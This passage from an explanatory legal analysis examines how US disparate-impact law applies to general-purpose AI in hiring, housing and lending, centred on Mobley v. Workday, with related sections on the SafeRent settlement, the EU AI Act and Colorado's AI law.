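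### The housing rule

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) first issued a disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act in 2013. The first Trump administration replaced it with a narrower version in 2020, but a federal court blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD formally restored the 2013 approach in 2023, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete the rule without replacing it. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

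Deleting HUD's rule would change less than deleting the effects test did. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so only the Court or Congress can remove them. But courts would lose HUD's description of what each side has to prove, and HUD would have even less reason to bring cases.

HUD can also influence state enforcement because it helps fund state and local fair housing agencies. In March 2026, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued HUD, alleging that its guidance makes this funding conditional on limiting protections that go beyond federal law (National Law Review, *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*, 2026).

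### The states' response

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, published joint guidance on discrimination law. They argue in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General) that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact claims remain legal and enforceable. The guidance covers lending, housing and employment, among other fields, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

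The attorneys general agree with the Justice Department that unequal results can expose hidden intent, but not that exposing it is the doctrine's only purpose. They think the doctrine also removes unintended barriers that have no good justification. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, similarly argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal standard for any screening tool should be whether it measures what the job requires. This view fits the facts of *Griggs* better, because a useless test harms qualified people whatever the employer's motive, but it does less to answer the worry about quotas.

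The guidance creates no new duties, so state statutes matter more. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade group, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have acted to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that the state's fair lending law still covers disparate impact, and Maryland amended its housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. DCI Consulting reports that some states have also adopted the Uniform Guidelines for hiring, so the four-fifths rule will still apply there even if the EEOC withdraws it.

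### What still binds whom

A company's exposure under federal law now depends on the kind of decision it makes.

| Decision | Federal law | Can a person still claim disparate impact? | Position of the federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | Yes, because Congress wrote the claim into the law | The EEOC does not investigate these claims |
| Renting and home loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* | HUD has proposed to delete its rule |
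| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | ECOA | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | The CFPB does not recognize these claims |

Rejected job applicants and tenants keep their rights but have lost the help of federal investigators. A federal agency can demand a company's records before it sues, but an individual usually has to describe the disparity convincingly enough to get a case started before seeing any data. The disparity only becomes visible across thousands of decisions, so losing that help may matter as much as the changes in the law.

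Borrowers who want a credit card or a car loan have lost the most legal protection, and what protection they still have depends on where they live. A New Yorker can rely on the state's fair lending law. A borrower in Mississippi, the only state without a credit discrimination statute according to NCLC, would have to persuade a federal court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

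## Whether disparate-impact law can reach general-purpose AI

Federal law still lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and the main case testing that right against AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells features that compare applicants with job postings, so its software does less than a general-purpose model, which can judge an applicant in any way an employer describes. But the court has already had to consider what counts as the challenged practice and whether a software company can be held liable for it, and both questions are harder for general-purpose models.

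### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and been rejected every time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and another was for a job much like the contract work he was already doing for the same company. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

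A hundred rejections are more suspicious if the jobs were easier to get. If a qualified applicant has a 5 percent chance of passing each employer's first screening, and the decisions are independent, fewer than 1 in 100 such applicants would fail a hundred screenings in a row. If the chance is 2 percent, about 13 in 100 would. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims go ahead and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She did not have to decide how suspicious the rejections were, because at that stage a claim only has to be plausible.

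In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). More than 15,000 have joined. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin rejected that argument on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), but a higher court could still end the age claim later.

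Most recently, on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated. Workday called the claims false and said its technology considers only job qualifications, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

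### Which practice to challenge

A plaintiff has to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity. With a credit score this was usually easy, because the lender set a minimum and refused everyone below it. An employer that uses a general-purpose model chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides which answers lead to rejection, and any of these choices could cause the disparity.

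Suppose an employer tells a model to select only applicants who would fit the company's culture. An expert runs the same applications through that model and a rival one, first with the employer's instruction and then with a plain list of job requirements. The table shows the share of each group that gets selected.

| | Employer's instruction | Plain list of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's model | 42% of group A, 30% of group B | 41% of group A, 39% of group B |
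| Rival model | 41% of group A, 37% of group B | 41% of group A, 40% of group B |

The employer's combination of model and instruction produces a gap of 12 points. Changing the model cuts the gap to 4 points, and changing the instruction cuts it to 2. The employer could therefore blame the model, and the model's developer could blame the instruction.

Title VII partly addresses this by allowing a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. Here the expert has separated them, so the plaintiff would do better to challenge the combination of elements. The employer used that combination on every applicant, and a court would probably accept it as a particular practice.

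A claim against a vendor that serves many employers is harder, because the plaintiff has to find something the employers share. Workday argued in 2024 that its tools vary from one customer to the next. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, since employers in many industries had rejected Mobley. In 2025 she treated the AI recommendation system as a single policy, but said Workday could later present evidence that it does not operate in a unified way. Workday now argues that the three challenged features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

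In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together, because local managers had used their own discretion over pay and promotions. It said a biased test given to every applicant would have been different. A general-purpose model that follows each employer's own instructions falls somewhere between the two. It resembles a biased test if the same gap between groups appears under very different instructions, and the managers' discretion if the gap appears only under some of them.

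### Who answers for the model

Lenders were legally responsible for refusing applicants because of their credit scores, but the companies that produced the scores were rarely sued. Employers are in a similar position, since Title VII holds them responsible for their selection procedures no matter who built them. Mobley v. Workday tests whether the vendor is responsible too.

Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She saw no basis in these laws for treating software differently from a person who does the same task. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because he had found the openings himself.

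Lin reasoned in part that nobody might otherwise be liable. At the hearing she described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, the victims have no claim for intentional discrimination against anyone.

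Lin also explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable as the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. For the same reason, the 2025 order leaves out applicants whom Workday's software screened only by criteria the employer had chosen.

A general-purpose model can fall on either side of this line, depending on its instructions. An employer might ask it to reject anyone without a nursing license, which is close to sorting a spreadsheet. If the employer asks for the ten best nurses, the model has to supply the criteria for a good nurse. Vendors therefore have a reason to make customers write detailed criteria, so that the vendors can describe the result as the customer's decision.

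The model's developer is further from the hiring decision than the vendor. Suppose a vendor uses another company's model to build a product that screens job applicants, and sells it to hospitals. The hospitals have delegated screening to the vendor, but the developer may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring. Under Lin's reasoning, the vendor is plausibly the hospitals' agent. The developer probably isn't, unless it sells the model for hiring or helps set up the screening.

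State law may reach further. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that California's employment discrimination law can apply to Workday directly, whether or not its customers are liable. The law can protect applicants who live outside California because, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Several leading AI developers are also based in California, but a plaintiff would still have to show that a developer took part in hiring on an employer's behalf.

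### Whom to compare

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups of people who faced the same practice. For a credit score, those people were one lender's applicants for one kind of loan. A general-purpose model has no single pool of applicants, since the same version may rank nurses for one company and warehouse staff for another, so its overall rejection rate would mean very little.

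Adding employers together can even create a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose two employers use the same model.

| | Selected, under 40 | Selected, 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Selective employer | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Less selective employer | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

Combined figures from several employers can suggest severe age discrimination even when each employer selects older and younger applicants at the same rate. This happens when older people mostly apply where few applicants succeed. Combined figures can also hide discrimination. If a model favors women at one employer and men at another, the two biases may cancel out in the total. Statisticians can avoid both mistakes by comparing applicants for the same job, then reporting the average difference across jobs and how much the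 differences vary.

In the 2025 order, Lin accepted that a policy's effect may vary among employers, as long as statistics can show its overall effect, but did not decide how to calculate that effect. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, so the method of averaging could matter a great deal.

The plaintiffs also have to show which applicants the software counted against. Under the 2025 order, applicants belong to the group if the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation, and it either went to the employer or rejected them automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, rates applicants as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." It is unclear whether a "good" rating is a recommendation, and Lin told the two sides to try to agree on which ratings are. A general-purpose model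 may instead write that someone is promising but has little management experience. Anyone calculating a rate from such answers would first have to decide what counts as a rejection.

### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs in the Workday case lack data on applicants' ages, much as lenders' customers lacked data on race. The existing evidence is scattered among hundreds of companies.

In May 2025 Lin expected that Workday could probably retrieve the necessary data, since its contracts allow it to produce customers' information under a court order. A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that this clause doesn't give Workday control of the data, so the plaintiffs could not force Workday to hand it over. Yet Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some subpoenaed customers had told the plaintiffs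 to ask Workday instead.

The plaintiffs also wanted the results of Workday's bias tests. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the tests to the plaintiffs. Beeler did order Workday to produce demographic reports about its own staff, since it uses the same tools to hire.

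This ruling gives other companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers. A company can still use a privileged test to fix its software, but outsiders can't use the test to find out whether the software needed fixing. The plaintiffs are partly to blame for the gaps in their evidence. Lin said in January 2026 that their lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel," according to Law360.

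According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include it. Graduation years could provide rough ages, as Lin suggested in 2025. These estimates would contain errors, but CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) cites Beeler for the point that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value."

### Showing cause when the model changes

An old scorecard decision is easy to recalculate, but a general-purpose model may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace it within months. The random variation is the smaller problem, because disparate impact concerns selection rates. If a model selects 40 percent of applicants from one group and 34 percent of otherwise identical applicants from another, enough runs will reveal the difference. Human interviewers are inconsistent too, and the Supreme Court held in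 *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that workers can challenge subjective decisions for their disparate impact.

Retired models are a more serious problem. The classes proposed in *Mobley* cover six years, during which a company using general-purpose models could have changed versions many times. If a biased version was in use for one year and unbiased versions for five, an average over all six would hide most of the effect. Testing the current version would not show how the biased one behaved. An old decision can be tested only if the employer has saved the application, the instruction, the model's answer and a record of the exact version, and somebody has kept that version available.

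The plaintiffs also have to prove that the software affected real decisions. Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI assessed them. Bot Mutiny adds the argument that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not.

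This comparison is weaker than it sounds because employers reject most applicants with or without AI, so people on both sides will describe many rejections. Comparing how the gap in selection rates between age groups changed would be more informative. Suppose that, at employers that switched a feature on, the selection rate for younger applicants was 6 percentage points higher than for older ones before the switch and 11 points higher afterwards. If the gap at similar employers without the feature rose from 6 to 7 points over the same period, the feature probably added about 4 points. The plaintiffs could do such a study with Workday's list of which employers enabled which features, if they could also get the applicants' ages and the employers' decisions.

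A rejection email sent in the middle of the night suggests that software rejected the applicant, but the software may only have applied an employer's rule, such as a requirement that applicants hold a certificate.

A plaintiff can start a case without knowing exactly how a model works. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint gave no facts about how the software could have counted these conditions against her. In June Lin allowed an amended version, which alleged that hiring algorithms can use employment gaps or signs of medical leave as proxies for illness. General-purpose models usually receive the whole résumé, so a plaintiff could easily make the same allegation against them, but would still need tests or data to prove it.

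### Business necessity for a tool built for no particular job

Credit scores did best on this element, because scoring companies could show from repayment records that the scores predicted default. An employer that uses a general-purpose model has no comparable evidence about its own jobs unless it collects some.

Disparate-impact law has dealt with general-purpose tests before. In *Griggs*, Duke Power used two off-the-shelf tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical understanding. The Supreme Court noted that neither was meant to measure the ability to learn a particular job. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), it held that an employer couldn't rely on a study of some jobs to justify using the same tests for others without showing that the jobs were similar. The Uniform Guidelines on employee selection add that a test's reputation or its publisher's claims can't replace evidence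 that it works. Similarly, a model's high scores on public benchmarks would be poor evidence that it works for a particular job.

An employer could defend the model in two ways. The first is to show that the instruction directly concerns the work. If a job requires fluent Spanish and the model checks for Spanish, the connection is clear without a statistical study, though the employer should check that the model judges fluency correctly. This defense gets weaker as the instruction gets vaguer, because an instruction like "choose the best candidates" contains very little that can be compared with the job's requirements.

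The other way is to compare the model's ratings with how employees later perform. Most employers hire too few people for this. If an employer finds a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and performance among 50 employees, a result at least that strong would appear by chance about 16 percent of the time. Credit scoring developers, by contrast, traditionally wanted at least 1,500 bad loans before building a scorecard. Employers could pool their records, but they would have to show that their jobs and instructions were alike. A new version of the model could also make the study out of date.

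On this element, the traditional law is therefore stricter for general-purpose models than it was for credit scores. The Justice Department's 2026 reading of Title VII would give employers an easier defense and reverse this difference if courts adopted it.

The group of older applicants in *Mobley* may never test the point. Under the Supreme Court's *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer accused of disparate impact by age only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to show necessity, and older workers can't win by pointing to a fairer alternative. The race and sex claims would fall under Title VII's stricter test, so it matters whether Judge Lin lets them proceed as class actions.

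### The SafeRent settlement

*Louis v. SafeRent*, a tenant-screening case filed in 2022, shows what can happen when a company applies a score to people it does not fit. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, tried to rent an apartment using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a low-income tenant's rent. The landlord turned her down because of a low score from SafeRent Solutions. She and another tenant alleged that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. They argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants more than others.

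If a voucher pays $1,400 of a $2,000 rent, the tenant owes only $600. A model that predicts whether similar people can pay the full $2,000 may be accurate for other tenants but underestimate this tenant's ability to pay. The landlord's interest in getting paid doesn't justify using the score unless someone has checked its accuracy for tenants with vouchers.

SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decide whom to accept, but in 2023 a federal judge let the fair housing claim go ahead, a year before Lin's similar ruling on Workday. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed, broadly, that for five years it would not give scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts validated the score for those applicants.

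The settlement set no precedent, and SafeRent's score was much closer to a credit score than to a general-purpose model. But the remedy would also suit a general-purpose model. A court or regulator could let a company keep using a model where evidence supports it and make the company stop using it for groups or purposes it hasn't been tested on.

### Cheaper searches for a fairer alternative

Finding a fairer alternative is the element of a disparate-impact case that general-purpose AI makes easiest, at least for the employer. With credit scores, it meant building a rival scoring model. An employer that uses a general-purpose model can change the instruction in minutes, run old applications through several competing models, and compare the results for a few cents each.

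Testing many instructions to find a less discriminatory one can produce false successes. Suppose an employer tries 100 instructions, each of which actually selects group A 5 percentage points more often than group B. It tests each on 500 new applicants per group, about 40 percent of whom get selected. Chance will typically move each measured gap by about 3 points either way. The best-looking of the 100 will probably seem to favor group B by nearly 3 points, so the employer will think it has solved the problem even though the instruction still favors group A by 5. The employer has to test that instruction again on different applicants before relying on it. In audits of lending decisions by language models, instructions not to discriminate often failed to reduce the gap, which is another reason to check.

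The alternative also has to serve the employer's purpose. If nobody has measured how well the current model picks employees, the plaintiff can't show that another model picks them equally well and would lose on this element. But an employer that can't show its own model works should already have lost on business necessity.

Plaintiffs can search for a fairer version only if they can get the instruction and a sample of applications. An employer that privately finds a fairer version may be able to keep the result from the court if lawyers directed the search. Cheap testing would help enforcement more if companies had to keep records of the alternatives they tried and why they rejected them.

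### Why legal scholars disagree

Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that Title VII would do little against discriminatory data mining. Their main reason is that employers can usually justify a model by showing that it predicts a legitimate outcome, even if past prejudice shaped the data. They also doubt that judges could easily agree on how to correct such a model without reopening the dispute over whether the law should address inequality itself.

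Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, shares the worry about justification but thinks the law can adapt. A data-mining model is built from correlations with the outcome the employer chose, so asking whether it is related to that outcome is almost circular. Kim proposes requiring employers to show instead that the model is statistically sound and does not rely on biased or unrepresentative data.

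*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) is more optimistic. A human manager can hide a motive or be unaware of it, whereas an investigator can examine an algorithm's training data and the outcome it predicts, and can rerun it with different inputs. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have a duty to search for fairer models, because equally accurate models can differ in their disparities.

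The pessimists' strongest point applies better to credit scores than to general-purpose models, because a scoring company can defend its product with a proven correlation, while an employer that simply asks a language model for the best candidates has no correlation to show. The optimists' strongest point depends on what outsiders can access. They can run many general-purpose models themselves, which they could never do with a lender's private scorecard, but they can't reconstruct an employer's decisions without its instructions and applications. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have had great trouble getting such records.

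Disparate-impact law seems able to reach an employer that uses one model consistently on many applicants, and probably a vendor that sells the screening as a service. It is poorly suited to the developer of a model that thousands of companies use in different ways. Even if that model excludes the same people everywhere, each employer's figures may look acceptable, and the harm may not result from any single company's decision.

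### The European Union's list of uses

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies involved before anyone has to prove a disparity. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness or calculating their credit scores (except to detect fraud), screening job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. They do not include pricing car or home insurance, for which American insurers make heavy use of credit data.

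The listing depends on the system's purpose, not its technique, so the same duties apply to a language model and a conventional machine-learning model if a bank uses them to assess borrowers. But the system must first count as AI under the Act. A points table written by hand probably doesn't, and lawyers disagree about some simple statistical scorecards.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, document how the system works, build in logging and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. Under the Act, a bank that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scoring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on these duties. American courts would instead have to use agency law to work out how to divide responsibility.

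If companies keep the required logs and documents, regulators will have much of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack. But the Act doesn't limit the size of a disparity, so a company could meet its duties and still reject one group far more often than another. Someone who objects to the result would have to rely on Europe's separate discrimination laws.

### Colorado's law and the dispute over accuracy

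Colorado came closest to an American version of the European approach. A 2024 state law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. The legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it violated developers' freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state.

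Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect. The new version contains the disclosure and correction rules due in January 2027 but drops the duty of care, so it doesn't separately require companies to look for disparities. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

The federal government objected that the first Colorado law might force AI to give false answers. An executive order of December 2025 cited that law as an example and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. A policy statement can guide the agency's own cases, but it can't by itself repeal a state's discrimination law, and judges would decide whether that law conflicts with the federal ban.

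The argument about truth has some force for a calibrated credit score. If 20 percent of people with a certain score default, and a state made the lender report 10 percent for one group, the reported figure would be wrong. But disparate-impact law does not normally require this. A lender can keep the estimate and change its cutoff, or switch to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups.

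The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model that rates a job applicant as a poor fit. The rating is accurate or inaccurate only in relation to an outcome, such as how well the person would do the job. Until it has compared the model's ratings with employees' actual performance, the employer has no evidence that changing a rating would make it less accurate.
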